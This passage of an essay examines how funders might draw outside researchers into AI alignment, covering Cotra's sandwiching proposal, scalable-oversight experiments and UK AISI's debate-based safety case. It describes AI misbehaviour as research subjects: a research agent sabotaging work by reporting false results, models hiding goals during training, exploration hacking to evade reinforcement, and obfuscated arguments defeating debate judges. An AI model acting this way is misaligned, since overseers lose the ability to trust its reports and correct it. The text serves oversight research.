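Economists have better evidence on how scientists respond to money. Myers studied competitions at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that work much like a funder's request for proposals. He worked out how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction from three things: the sum on offer, how similar the scientist's past work was to the topic, and whether the scientist applied. He measured similarity with an algorithm that compares two documents and gives most weight to rare topics that both discuss often.

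Myers found that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a scientist one standard deviation further from their current work. A 2018 version of the study put this at an extra $1 million a year. The move is a small one. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers gives a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys as a closer next project than usual, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV as an average one. The fourfold increase is what it takes to get the scientist to choose the average project over the closer one. By this standard, a move from virology to AI alignment is far outside anything Myers measured.

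Money also mattered much less than how well a topic fit a scientist's past work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reported that scientists whose past work was in the top 1% for similarity to a topic were far more likely to apply. Being in that group had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. If alignment grants followed the same pattern, a call aimed at the roughly 90,000 academics in Leech's estimate would draw mainly on the 900 or so whose work was most similar to the topic. Rewriting the problem to be closer to other researchers' work would widen that group more than increasing the prize would.

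These results support a moderate version of Yudkowsky's claim. Interest and expertise matter more than money, and a funder who offers only money will pay a lot to change scientists' research topics slightly. But scientists did change topics, and the 2018 version found that directed research had similar costs and benefits to research that scientists chose themselves. Paying a lot to redirect scientists can therefore still be worthwhile.

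Some of the price may reflect the topics. NIH staff told Myers that they often used targeted calls to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants, and scientists may have left those gaps because the work did not appeal to them. Lobbying by patients' groups could have the opposite effect, by steering calls towards topics with good scientific prospects. If dislike of the topics raised the price, it would cost less to draw researchers to an alignment question they found attractive.

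### The price of scientific freedom

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern studied how much pay scientists give up for jobs with more room for science, such as freedom to publish. Comparing salaries across scientists is misleading, because the most able tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern instead compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received before accepting one. Offers with more room for science came with lower wages, even when he left out academic jobs. This result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person, as one would expect if ability hides the trade-off.

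Later surveys found that scientists differ widely in how much they value this freedom. Roach and Sauermann, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists about industrial jobs that allowed or restricted publishing, and some were willing to give up publishing without extra pay. Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* and also found some who were unwilling to give it up. A funder who needs close control over a project should therefore look for people who do not mind that control, instead of offering everyone more money.

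Most alignment grants let researchers publish, and scientists value publishing enough to take a pay cut for it. Freedom to choose the topic and method would make a grant more attractive still, but it also lets a project drift from the funder's goal. A funder can grant part of that freedom by fixing the question and leaving the method open. This is safest when most ways of answering the question would be useful.

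How well these findings apply to alignment depends on what makes it hard for researchers to change direction. A theorist moving to alignment doesn't need biomedical equipment, a single piece of which can cost more than $100,000, but still has to learn a new subject and give up one they chose because they liked it. NIH grants mainly pay for research, so Myers measured how scientists respond to research budgets, and a large personal salary might have a different effect. Stern's data do concern personal pay, but his biologists were at the start of their careers and had less to give up than a professor does. AI researchers in industry may be harder to attract than either group, because some of them earn more than any grant is likely to offer.

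The finding that scientists care about what they work on probably transfers to alignment research, since it appears in both hiring and grant applications, but the dollar figures probably don't. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to help scientists change the focus of their laboratories. An alignment funder could usefully try one, for example by paying a mathematician for six months of reading and conversation, after which both sides would decide whether to continue.

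### The median researcher problem

Even if each grant is worthwhile, a large number of them could change the field. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that the median researcher in a technical field, rather than the best, decides which work succeeds, because most readers, reviewers and teachers are of ordinary ability. His example was psychology, where he thought the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognise bad studies but the typical researcher did not. Weak findings became famous and later failed to replicate.

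Wentworth applied this to a proposal for $100 billion a year of public money for alignment. He expected the money to attract so many people whose projects were about alignment in name only that they would soon make up more than 90% of the field. They would then set its standards and teach its newcomers, and officials who asked for an expert would usually get one of them. Good researchers would still exist but would have trouble finding one another. He compared them to a farmer in a folk tale who ties a ribbon round the tree where a leprechaun's gold is buried, then returns to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest. He said he would rather alignment had no funding than public funding.

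People who disagreed with him pointed out that alignment was far from flooded, since it had fewer researchers than linguistics, itself a small field. One argued that universities already support plenty of specialised research that politicians do not understand, and credited France's success in pure mathematics to its many secure, publicly funded posts. Another said that machine learning still makes good progress despite being huge and largely publicly funded, and thought that frequent experiments and strict conferences, which reject about three quarters of submissions, might explain this.

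Wentworth answered that alignment lacks such tests where it most needs them. Cancer research had wasted a lot of money, in his view, but clinical trials eventually showed which treatments worked. The most dangerous failures of AI are the ones nobody anticipates, so a field that concentrates on problems with quick feedback will tend to miss them. Another commenter made a similar point about mathematics. Anyone with the training can check whether a proof in an alignment paper is correct, but it is much harder to check whether the proof has any connection to real AI systems.

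Wentworth's argument is a stronger objection to some funders than to others. He said that a key variable was how well the funders understood the field, and he thought private alignment funders had so far understood it well enough to pick out useful work. A longtermist funder who pays ten carefully chosen outsiders does not create a new majority. The danger grows if the funder pays hundreds and then asks them to review the next round of applications. One of Wentworth's critics, however, said that most grantmakers in AI safety relied on superficial markers and seldom went into technical detail. If so, private money could produce the same result more slowly.

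A related worry is that work only loosely tied to alignment can unintentionally absorb money and prestige. Another participant in the wider debate complained that researchers and governments put resources into projects that sound helpful but miss the core of the problem, and that each new term for that core soon takes on a broader meaning. Applicants who overstate their relevance make this worse. Someone replied that a field can accept allies readily while setting a high standard for what it funds. The same person denied that most AI-safety-inspired research on present-day harms had hijacked anything, since nearly all alignment work can be justified on both short-term and long-term grounds.

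That reply is persuasive about how funders should treat researchers, but less persuasive about how they should spend money. A funder loses nothing by being friendly to researchers who work on biased or unreliable AI systems, and some of their methods may prove useful. But companies will fix some problems anyway because customers complain about them, and money spent on those problems can't be spent on problems that customers cannot see.

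### Advancing AI capabilities

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Training systems on human feedback, for example, was partly an alignment idea, and it helped turn language models into popular products. A researcher who worries about catastrophe has a reason to consider this before publishing, while one who doesn't may see the more capable system as the best part of the result. If a researcher makes all the small choices in a project in favour of performance, the project's relevance, as defined in the two-effort model, can even become negative.

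Wentworth considered this a bigger objection to public funding than wasted money. He was unsure whether a large amount of poorly targeted money would do good or harm if he ignored its effect on capabilities, but he was fairly confident that it would do harm once he included that effect. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* acknowledged that outreach could also do harm, because approaching a thousand leading researchers about the power of future AI might encourage more of them to race to build it first.

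The researchers in that proposal already worked on AI, however, so spending three months on alignment would also take them away from advancing capabilities. One commenter objected that employers would be furious to lose their staff, which supports the point that the absence would slow those employers down. A grant to a mathematician or a psychologist who would not otherwise have worked on AI takes nothing away from capabilities research, so any effect on that research would be to speed it up. But most of what they produce, such as a proof about the limits of oversight or a study of human judgement, would do little to help a company build a stronger model. The risk is concentrated among machine-learning researchers who train models, and when funding them, the funder has to consider both what the grant might speed up and what it would interrupt.

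### Researchers who share the goal also have careers

Real longtermists need jobs, enjoy their friends' approval and prefer experiments that work. People who argue against funding outsiders compare them instead with an ideal colleague who makes every small choice for the sake of the long-run future. The safety researchers who reinvented existing interpretability methods were presumably following their own community's habits, and the critic who said that grantmakers rely on superficial markers was describing a field in which many people care about existential risk. One participant in the argument with Wentworth thought most people were too easily influenced by others to judge whether their own projects were sound.

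People who share a goal can still disagree about what would serve it. Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe and knew the subject well, but they disagreed about whether a whole line of research was promising. A funder who hires for shared values can get researchers who, in good faith, base thousands of small choices on a mistaken theory. Someone who doesn't hold that theory might notice the mistake.

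In the two-effort model, a longtermist has a high value of *b* but still responds to α, the reward for merit. When the two kinds of effort compete (*k* = 0.5) and the reward for merit is 1, a longtermist with a *b* of 1.5 puts 1.33 units of effort into relevance, while the outsider in the table, with a *b* of 1, puts in 0.67. If the longtermist is a young researcher who must publish to find a permanent post, and so faces a reward of 2, their effort on relevance also falls to 0.67. A tenured professor with no interest in the distant future may therefore stick to the funder's question as well as a longtermist who needs a job. A funder comparing applicants has reason to ask what each of them needs from the next few years, as well as what they believe.

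## Why safety goals are hard to turn into research problems

Most arguments for paying outside researchers assume that the funder has a good problem to give them. In 2021, Shlegeris thought such problems were scarce. In early 2022, Holden Karnofsky explained why he thought so too, in an appendix called *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*.

### Karnofsky's three categories

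Karnofsky sorted alignment research by how well it addressed the hardest parts of the problem and how easily a newcomer could contribute. A lot of it fitted existing academic and engineering traditions but did not necessarily aim at the hardest parts. He suspected that much of this work was really about making AI systems impress human evaluators, for commercial reasons, and he saw predictable limits to how far that goal overlaps with preventing a catastrophe. A lot of other research came from deep concern about existential catastrophe, but even very intelligent outsiders could barely understand its goals or intermediate results.

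Karnofsky also saw some research that was both relevant to the hardest parts and scoped well enough for newcomers to learn it and contribute fairly easily. He tended to think that only a "vanishingly small percentage" of alignment research met this standard. A larger share, though nowhere near half, fell short of it but was still work he would happily fund. He acknowledged that well-informed people disagreed about how much research met the standard. Some put the share very high, while others thought at most five people in the world were doing anything that even remotely qualified. The two sides disagree about which parts of the problem are hard, so counting papers would not settle the dispute.

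Karnofsky cared about this kind of research because it would let funders spend far more. If a relevant line of work suited academia, they could make it well funded and prestigious through fellowships, conferences, grants and prizes. He believed the big AI companies would hire for it too, and that many skilled people wanted such work but couldn't tell which projects qualified. A funder who can ask only for research "aimed at AI safety" has to trust each applicant's judgement about what matters. A funder with a well-scoped problem has already made most of that judgement and can choose people mainly for their ability.

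Luke Muehlhauser had already met the same obstacle while leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermists. The vast majority of his programme's grants had therefore supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. But since about 2015 the programme had struggled to find enough grants that met its standard, partly, he thought, because it was hard to scope projects for people who do not think about the issues as longtermists do. In a few cases the project involved information that was risky to share. More often, the best way to approach a question depended on which outcomes the researcher had in mind.

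### Why such problems are hard to write

Before anyone can scope a problem, someone has to decide that it is worth solving. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals for AI governance with other experienced people, and reported very little consensus on which would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers existential risk. A commenter who had helped governments with long-term planning replied that he had found it fairly easy to identify useful goals, such as equipping officials with influence over AI to make good decisions. Muehlhauser answered that people disagreed about that goal too, since some thought it harmful and others thought it would not matter much. Unpublished attempts to settle such questions had usually failed to convince anyone not already sympathetic.

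Technical alignment has a similar gap. Karnofsky knew of fewer than ten people, including part-timers, who were explicitly comparing the value of different research programmes. He was not sure that leading researchers should do this, since they usually follow their intuitions, perhaps for good reason. But when so few people make these comparisons, a funder hears mostly from advocates of particular programmes. If it pays outsiders to work on one researcher's favourite problem, it is betting that the researcher's theory is right, and the outsiders may be unable to tell how contested that theory is.

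Researchers also have to work with systems that differ from the ones they are worried about. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, another piece by Karnofsky, compares this to studying human medicine by experimenting only on lab mice. Even if people learn to make roughly human-level AI systems safe, systems far beyond human ability could behave in ways nobody can foresee. Karnofsky likened preparing for them to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials. Any problem a funder writes today therefore includes a guess about what will carry over to later systems. A specialist may remember that guess and revise it as models improve, but an outsider who has only the written problem may never learn of it.

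Success can be hard to recognise too. The firms that posted problems on InnoCentive knew what a solution would look like, but Karnofsky could not easily describe even an imaginary experiment that would make him confident an AI system was safe, let alone one that would justify the $1 billion prize he hoped funders might offer. He suggested writing down a naive experiment, explaining what was wrong with it, and trying again. One of his starting points was to train a model on ratings from people who spend little time on each answer, then ask more careful raters whether its answers are good. If they approve, that is some evidence that the model learned to be helpful rather than to fool its raters. But a very capable model might fool the careful raters as well. Karnofsky would have counted it as progress if optimists and pessimists agreed in advance that some result, however unrealistic, would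 change their minds.

Making a goal precise can also remove the part that mattered. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was drafting a proposal that used GPT-3, a large language model made by OpenAI. Evan Hubinger of MIRI, who had much the same goal in mind, suggested asking researchers simply to make GPT-3 answer questions honestly. Cotra feared that they would correct mistakes people could easily spot, when the important case is a model that knows more than the people checking it. Hubinger accepted the point, but worried that her version, which asked for models that were useful at difficult tasks, would produce a lot of irrelevant product engineering.

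Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the same draft, recommended describing the difficulty sharply, giving a few examples and leaving the method open, because he thought 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning do not work well. Cotra made the draft less prescriptive, but doubted that she had found the right balance between prescribing too much and being too vague.

Some safety goals are much easier to make concrete than others. A contributor to *The role of academia in AI Safety* thought it easier to work on honest AI, or on systems that exploit flaws in how people measure their performance, than on "value clarification", which deals with what people's values really are. A funder who picks the problems that are easiest to write down will tend to neglect ones like value clarification. Other critics call this "streetlighting", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street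 lamp because the light is better.

Few people can turn safety goals into research problems. They need to understand the arguments about alignment well enough to know what a problem must preserve, and another discipline well enough to know what its members can solve. Cotra said that few people understood Paul Christiano's theoretical work well enough to design good projects from its concepts, and that funders and reviewers could not tell whether such projects had succeeded. She thought this work needed close collaboration with Christiano, so the supply of projects depended on his time. Another researcher thought most people able to get into a machine-learning PhD programme could do useful safety work if they were motivated and had a good mentor. But mentors were scarce and gave their time to the strongest candidates.

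Specialists can save time by writing many problems from a single argument, as researchers do when they divide a safety case into smaller claims. Cotra instead wrote a general recipe that others could use to produce their own projects.

### Cotra's proposal

Cotra started from the gap between what a model could do and what it did when asked. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text, including a huge amount of medical text. She thought the model could probably give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but because it was trained to predict text, it might answer a question about symptoms as a random internet user would. The challenge was to get the model's best advice, and to know that it was the best, when the model had learned more about medicine than the people training it knew.

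Cotra called such models "narrowly superhuman", meaning better at some task than a particular group of people, such as online workers hired to rate answers, though not necessarily better than everyone. She wanted researchers to practise on these models because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than almost anyone at almost everything.

For the experiments themselves she proposed "sandwiching", which places the model's ability between those of two groups of people. In outline:

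1. Experts train a model on a task, using their own demonstrations and feedback. The result sets the standard.
2. People with much less expertise try to train a model to the same standard without any help from the experts. They can divide the task among themselves, or have AI systems explain terms and summarise sources.
3. The researchers compare the two results.

People who can't program might try to train a model to write code, or people who speak only French might try to train one to translate into English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts would give a score of 90 to a model trained by experts and 60 to one the non-experts trained without any special technique. If a new technique raises the non-experts' score to 81, it has closed 70% of the 30-point gap. With a more advanced system, everyone may be in the non-experts' position, but in these experiments experts can still check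 the answers.

Cotra listed several signs that a project fit the research goal. It should probably adjust an existing large model, because making the model bigger would improve its raw ability without showing how to supervise it. The task should be "fuzzy", meaning that no simple formula can score the output, as with giving advice or writing stories. The board game Go was unsuitable because a win or loss already gives an exact score. The project should involve real people's judgements, and the finished model should be useful, as a check that the researchers had chosen a hard enough task.

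The recipe is easy to give to other researchers because it supplies most of what a well-scoped problem needs: boundaries, suggested methods and a way to recognise success. A researcher can measure the gap between two groups without any view on the long-run future. Cotra thought much of the work would be engineering, managing paid participants and common-sense problem-solving, with one experienced person keeping a larger team on target. She also expected funders and other scientists to find the results easier to judge than those of more theoretical work.

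Cotra wanted more effective altruists to be able to contribute, and was not writing mainly for outsiders. She thought a good software engineer from that community could retrain in six to twelve months. She cared who did the work and why, because she thought an engineer using human feedback to improve Facebook's newsfeed would be less likely to keep asking questions relevant to the long run. Shlegeris, however, hoped in his reply to Aird that work like Cotra's would make it easier for people less aligned with the movement to do something useful.

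### Objections to the proposal

John Wentworth worried mainly that people reward what looks good to them. If non-experts train a model on their own approval, it can learn to make mistakes that they can't see. He insisted that experts, and any data from them, be kept out of training completely. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised this more.

They differed on whether anyone could close the gap. Wentworth compared the non-experts to a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, and the model to a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. People have had this problem for centuries, he said, yet an owner who is also a legal expert will usually still get a better contract. Cotra thought too little work had gone into the AI version to know whether it was easy or very hard. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that an owner with a year to study the law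 might do as well as the expert. Few contracts justify a year of study, but a large team of AI systems might do something equivalent. Wentworth noted that this assumes the problem can be split into small parts.

Wentworth's objection is partly a reason to run the experiment, because if the non-experts accept polished but wrong answers, the experts will mark those answers down at the end. His prediction about researchers is harder to answer. He thought producing an impressive result was much easier than solving the hard part, so the most impressive projects would probably avoid the hard part. A funder can reduce this risk by insisting on the final expert check, but that works only where people agree on who the experts are. Another commenter pointed out that paid raters and professional ethicists might disagree about abortion without either group being mistaken, in which case matching the "experts"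 would not count as success.

Another objection was that Cotra's projects did not directly address models that hide their real goals during training. Cotra agreed that this was a weakness, but replied that no equally practical kind of research addressed the danger directly either, and that much of the risk came from more ordinary failures. She also expected milder deception to appear first, in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, where researchers could study it. Yudkowsky and Hubinger put more hope in understanding what a model is "thinking", and Cotra added that idea to her post, though she was unsure how to turn it into a project. In 2022, after describing how naive training methods could lead to an AI takeover, she said she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching as a way to test better methods.

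Cotra also anticipated the objection that her projects looked much like building a profitable product. She answered that companies pick the easiest tasks that will sell, use the best supervisors they can hire and improve results with bigger models or special-purpose fixes. Researchers on her projects would pick difficult tasks, do without the best supervisors, keep the model the same size and look for methods that work in many fields. These differences are real, but a funder would have to write them into the terms of any grant to researchers who did not share Cotra's aims.

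### What researchers built on sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first published experiment, in which the AI company Anthropic and the data-labelling firm Surge AI tested whether people could get reliable answers by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. "Scalable oversight" means supervision that keeps working when a model knows more than its supervisors.

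Surge AI recruited ten participants and split them between two multiple-choice tests. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many specialised subjects. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a roughly 5,000-word story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each test had 100 questions. Participants using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

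Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design in two ways and explained both. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Bowman and colleagues argued that success through conversation alone is nearly as informative as success in the full design, because people could later use the good answers to train the model. An answer key is a fair substitute for experts on a multiple-choice test, but few of the fuzzy tasks that interested Cotra, such as giving advice, have one.

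The results also leave out one participant from each test. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, compared with 57% and 49% for the others in their groups, and did better than the model. Including them would probably have violated the assumption that participants lacked something the model could provide. But someone who already scores 89% can improve by at most 11 points, so leaving them out probably made the average benefit look larger.

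The assistant in the experiment made frequent mistakes, but its developers had trained it to be helpful and nobody had given it a reason to mislead anyone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that weak supervisors can control a stronger, misaligned model, although someone in a later online discussion cited it as proof. Bowman and colleagues described a harder test called debate, in which a model also argues for wrong answers as persuasively as it can. The benefit also may not carry over to other tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in other studies of people working with AI, the benefits depended heavily on the task.

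Later researchers used the idea more loosely. Bowman's group went on to "artificial sandwiching", in which one language model supervises another, largely avoiding the difficulties of working with human participants. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a large model on imperfect labels from a smaller one, among the methods assessed by sandwiching. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also connects its work to sandwiching, but it is about helping models do well on hard tasks for which human supervision may not be available.

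Cotra had written that a project probably doesn't count if it doesn't deal with humans. By that test, much of this work had moved away from her proposal. It is still relevant to her larger goal, because people may well rely on AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. But it can't show whether tired, hurried or overconfident people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers have a reason to avoid experiments with people, which are slower and more expensive, so a longtermist funder has a reason to pay for them specifically.

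Cotra foresaw that sandwiching would become harder as models improve, because it needs experts who are better than the model. She suggested giving both groups AI assistance, or checking a model's predictions against what later happened. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) takes up the same problem for questions that cross several specialities, where no single expert knows the answer. A cardiologist, for example, may still be able to say that one proposed diagnosis is wrong.

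Such partial judgements are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has *K* options, only one of them right, and the experts rule out one of the wrong options at random. A model with accuracy *A* answers wrongly a fraction 1 − *A* of the time, and each wrong answer has a 1 in (*K* − 1) chance of being the option that the experts ruled out. If *q* is the fraction of questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option, then

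*q* = (1 − *A*) ÷ (*K* − 1), so *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *q*

With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out one 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%, even though nobody has identified any right answers. The formula overestimates accuracy if experts tend to rule out the most obviously wrong options, because a good model would avoid those anyway. Even so, the method keeps human judgement in the experiment and addresses a difficulty that will grow as AI systems advance. A statistician could work on the method without any interest in the long-run future.

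*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) returned to something closer to Cotra's original design. A non-expert tries to get a language model to write a product requirements document, which tells software developers what to build. The non-expert has an aim in mind but can't fully specify it or reliably check the result. As Cotra wanted, the task is fuzzy and an expert comes in only at the end, as an evaluator. Research on this task is also plainly useful to companies that sell AI coding tools.

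AI companies were already working on the general problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described scalable oversight as close to the leading AI companies' best guess at how to align future systems, and Transformer reported that AI companies and well-resourced non-profits increasingly do the safety work that universities once might have done. Cotra's problem therefore stayed relevant and attracted researchers, but a company had its own reasons to run the first experiment. Papers seldom state their authors' motives, so we can't tell from the later work how many people took up the problem without sharing her concerns.

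A longtermist funder's grant makes less difference because the companies are also interested in this work. One critic suspected, with low confidence, that companies will adopt easily found oversight methods anyway if the methods make models more capable, and will ignore them otherwise. Even if that is only partly true, a funder should leave studies of better product documents to the companies. It has more reason to pay for sandwiching experiments that no product needs, such as ones in which real people supervise a model deliberately trained to mislead them.

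## Breaking a safety argument into problems for other fields

Unlike Cotra, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to get many problems out of one long argument. The argument is a safety case, which uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In the agenda it published in May 2025, UK AISI described a method with four steps:

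1. Researchers take a promising proposal for aligning AI and sketch the safety case that a developer relying on it would have to make. The sketch can assume results that nobody has yet.
2. They look for claims with little or no evidence behind them.
3. They restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as game theory, cognitive science or complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires).
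4. They find experts in that field who do not yet work on alignment, and fund them.

The expert needs to understand the problem and its assumptions, but not the whole safety case. In a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau, a member of the team, said he wanted many researchers to attempt each problem in parallel. UK AISI thought there were already enough problems for ten times as many alignment theorists, and that most could be solved in any order. Three years earlier, Karnofsky had thought such problems were extremely rare. UK AISI also warned that many problems on its list were not yet concrete enough to work on.

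### From a safety claim to a question in mathematics

The team's first sketch was about debate, a training method in which two AI systems criticise each other's answers before a human judge. For example, one system might write a large program while the other looks for flaws. They argue about one function, then one line, and finally which version of a code library the company uses. The judge can check that last point without understanding the rest. Developers then reward the systems according to the verdict, hoping that honest answers will be easier to defend than dishonest ones.

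*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent trained this way for its own research. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger the paper examines is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

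This table follows one line of their argument down to a question that a complexity theorist could work on.

| Level | Claim or question | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting | Four key claims |
| Key claim | If both debaters play nearly as well as possible, the agent is rarely wrong | Two subclaims |
| Subclaim | A full debate, covering every argument, would give mostly true answers even if slightly altered | Three further claims |
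| Stability | Small errors in the probabilities would not change the outcome | None |
| Open question | Has anyone found the right mathematical definition of stability? | Put to complexity theorists |

The other three key claims are that training teaches the agent to play well, that its error rate stays low once it is in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 1,000 actions before each reset, that one in 1,000 is bad, and that sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more before a reset is about one in ten million.

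The chain in the table starts from the claim about correct answers. Nobody can check those answers directly, since the method is meant for questions too hard for people to judge. Buhl and colleagues therefore compared the debate with an imaginary procedure, too large to run, that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each branch. A real debate follows one branch, much as a game of Go reveals the stronger player although it follows only one of many possible sequences of moves. The safety case depends on the real debate giving nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and on that approximation being good enough.

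The need for stability comes from a known weakness of debate called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false, so that neither side can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. A "prover" proposes the subclaims and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator wins.

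Some correct arguments also fail under these rules. If an argument has 50 independent steps that must all hold, and each is 99% likely, the conclusion is 61% likely. If each step is estimated at 97% instead, the conclusion falls to 22%. An honest prover has to find an argument that depends less on small differences in the estimates. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show that arguments about AI research are usually stable, so they left that part of the safety case blank. They noted that the protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

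UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* turned these worries into ten numbered questions about debate. The fourth was partly about whether the proof used the right definition of stability. One sign of a problem was that this definition multiplied the prover's work by 2^*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims. Ten subclaims multiply the work by about a thousand, and thirty by about a billion.

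### What theorists did with the question

In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the main theorem in an earlier version had an error because of how they defined stability. The old definition used the probability of each subclaim given others, and the new one uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and became co-authors.

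Three months later, the same three theorists and Brown-Cohen published a better protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) showed that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which theorists already used to study how many questions a checker must ask. Suppose Alice defends a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching an error. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error among them could mean the claim is false, and Bob's chance may be as low as one in 50.

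The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Under the new rules, Alice loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim and they debate it in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge. If Alice's original answer is wrong and there are *d* levels, then

chance of catching her in one debate ≥ 1 ÷ ρ^*d*

With ρ at 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and repeating the debate 300 times raises that chance to about 99%. If each claim split into 99 subclaims at every level, judging every branch would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask human judges questions, so further progress needs another assumption about how people judge.

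This is strong evidence that the lower part of the method can work. Theorists connected a gap in a safety argument to an established idea in their field, repaired the proof and found the limits of the approach. But their theorem doesn't complete the safety case, because Buhl and colleagues needed to know whether real arguments about AI research are stable. To find out, someone has to examine such arguments or test how much people's verdicts change when the evidence changes slightly.

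The theorists also had help beyond the written problem, since Brown-Cohen, who had led the original work, was a co-author. Li was funded by a Coefficient Giving grant to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Xun by an institute backed by the US National Science Foundation.

Some debate problems also interest theorists for reasons other than AI safety. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, including Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers University, asked how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. They proved that if a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

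The same formula can also give lower bounds on circuit size. If someone proved that a judge needs at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits for some problem with *n* bits of input, any circuit for that problem would need at least 8*n* gates. The best comparable bound known is about 5*n*, and improving it is a central aim of complexity theory. Theorists therefore have a professional reason to study how much human time debate requires. However, the result assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not help with obfuscated arguments, which arise because real debaters cannot search everywhere for a flaw.

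### Where the chain could fail

Solving a subproblem is only as useful as the safety argument it supports. Buhl and colleagues said their argument was not strong with the techniques of the time. If, for illustration, each of its four key claims had an independent 70% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 24% chance of holding. Proving one claim would raise this only to 34%, and a theorem that settled part of one claim would add less.

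The argument also covers only settings in which a few mistakes do little harm, and Buhl and colleagues doubted that the most dangerous superhuman systems would be used in such settings. Debate itself may not work. In experiments, it made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when that gap was small or absent.

Some of the subproblems would still matter if debate failed. Pfau hoped that most would also arise with other methods of oversight, and one reader of the agenda who did not expect debate to succeed still thought the subproblems broadly useful. This seems right for exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that the training cannot reinforce them. That could undermine any method that relies on rewards. But a better bound on how much computing power an estimator needs is of little use for methods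 that don't involve estimators.

A safety case can also lack a claim that it needs. For example, Buhl and colleagues worried that a debater could define a word differently in two subclaims, which a judge who sees only one of them would not notice. They found this gap, but they describe their belief that exploration hacking was the main obstacle to successful training as mostly a hunch. Outside experts may see only the bottom of the chain, so the institute still needs people who understand the whole argument and keep looking for flaws in it.

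The argument can change while people are working on its parts. Several of UK AISI's questions concern the old estimator. In separate questions, UK AISI asks theorists to reduce the computing power the estimator needs and to prove that its exponential-time algorithm is unavoidable. In the protocol from Li and colleagues, Bob only has to solve a standard optimisation problem and pick a subclaim. Someone who had spent a year on the old estimator could have produced a correct, publishable theorem about a protocol that now has a better successor. A funder can limit this waste by telling grantees promptly when the argument changes and letting them switch problems without a new application.

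### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, the largest test of its method so far, on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI sorted the project's questions by discipline, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could go straight to the relevant list, and chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. The project offered between £50,000 and £1 million, along with computing power and regular contact with a specialist.

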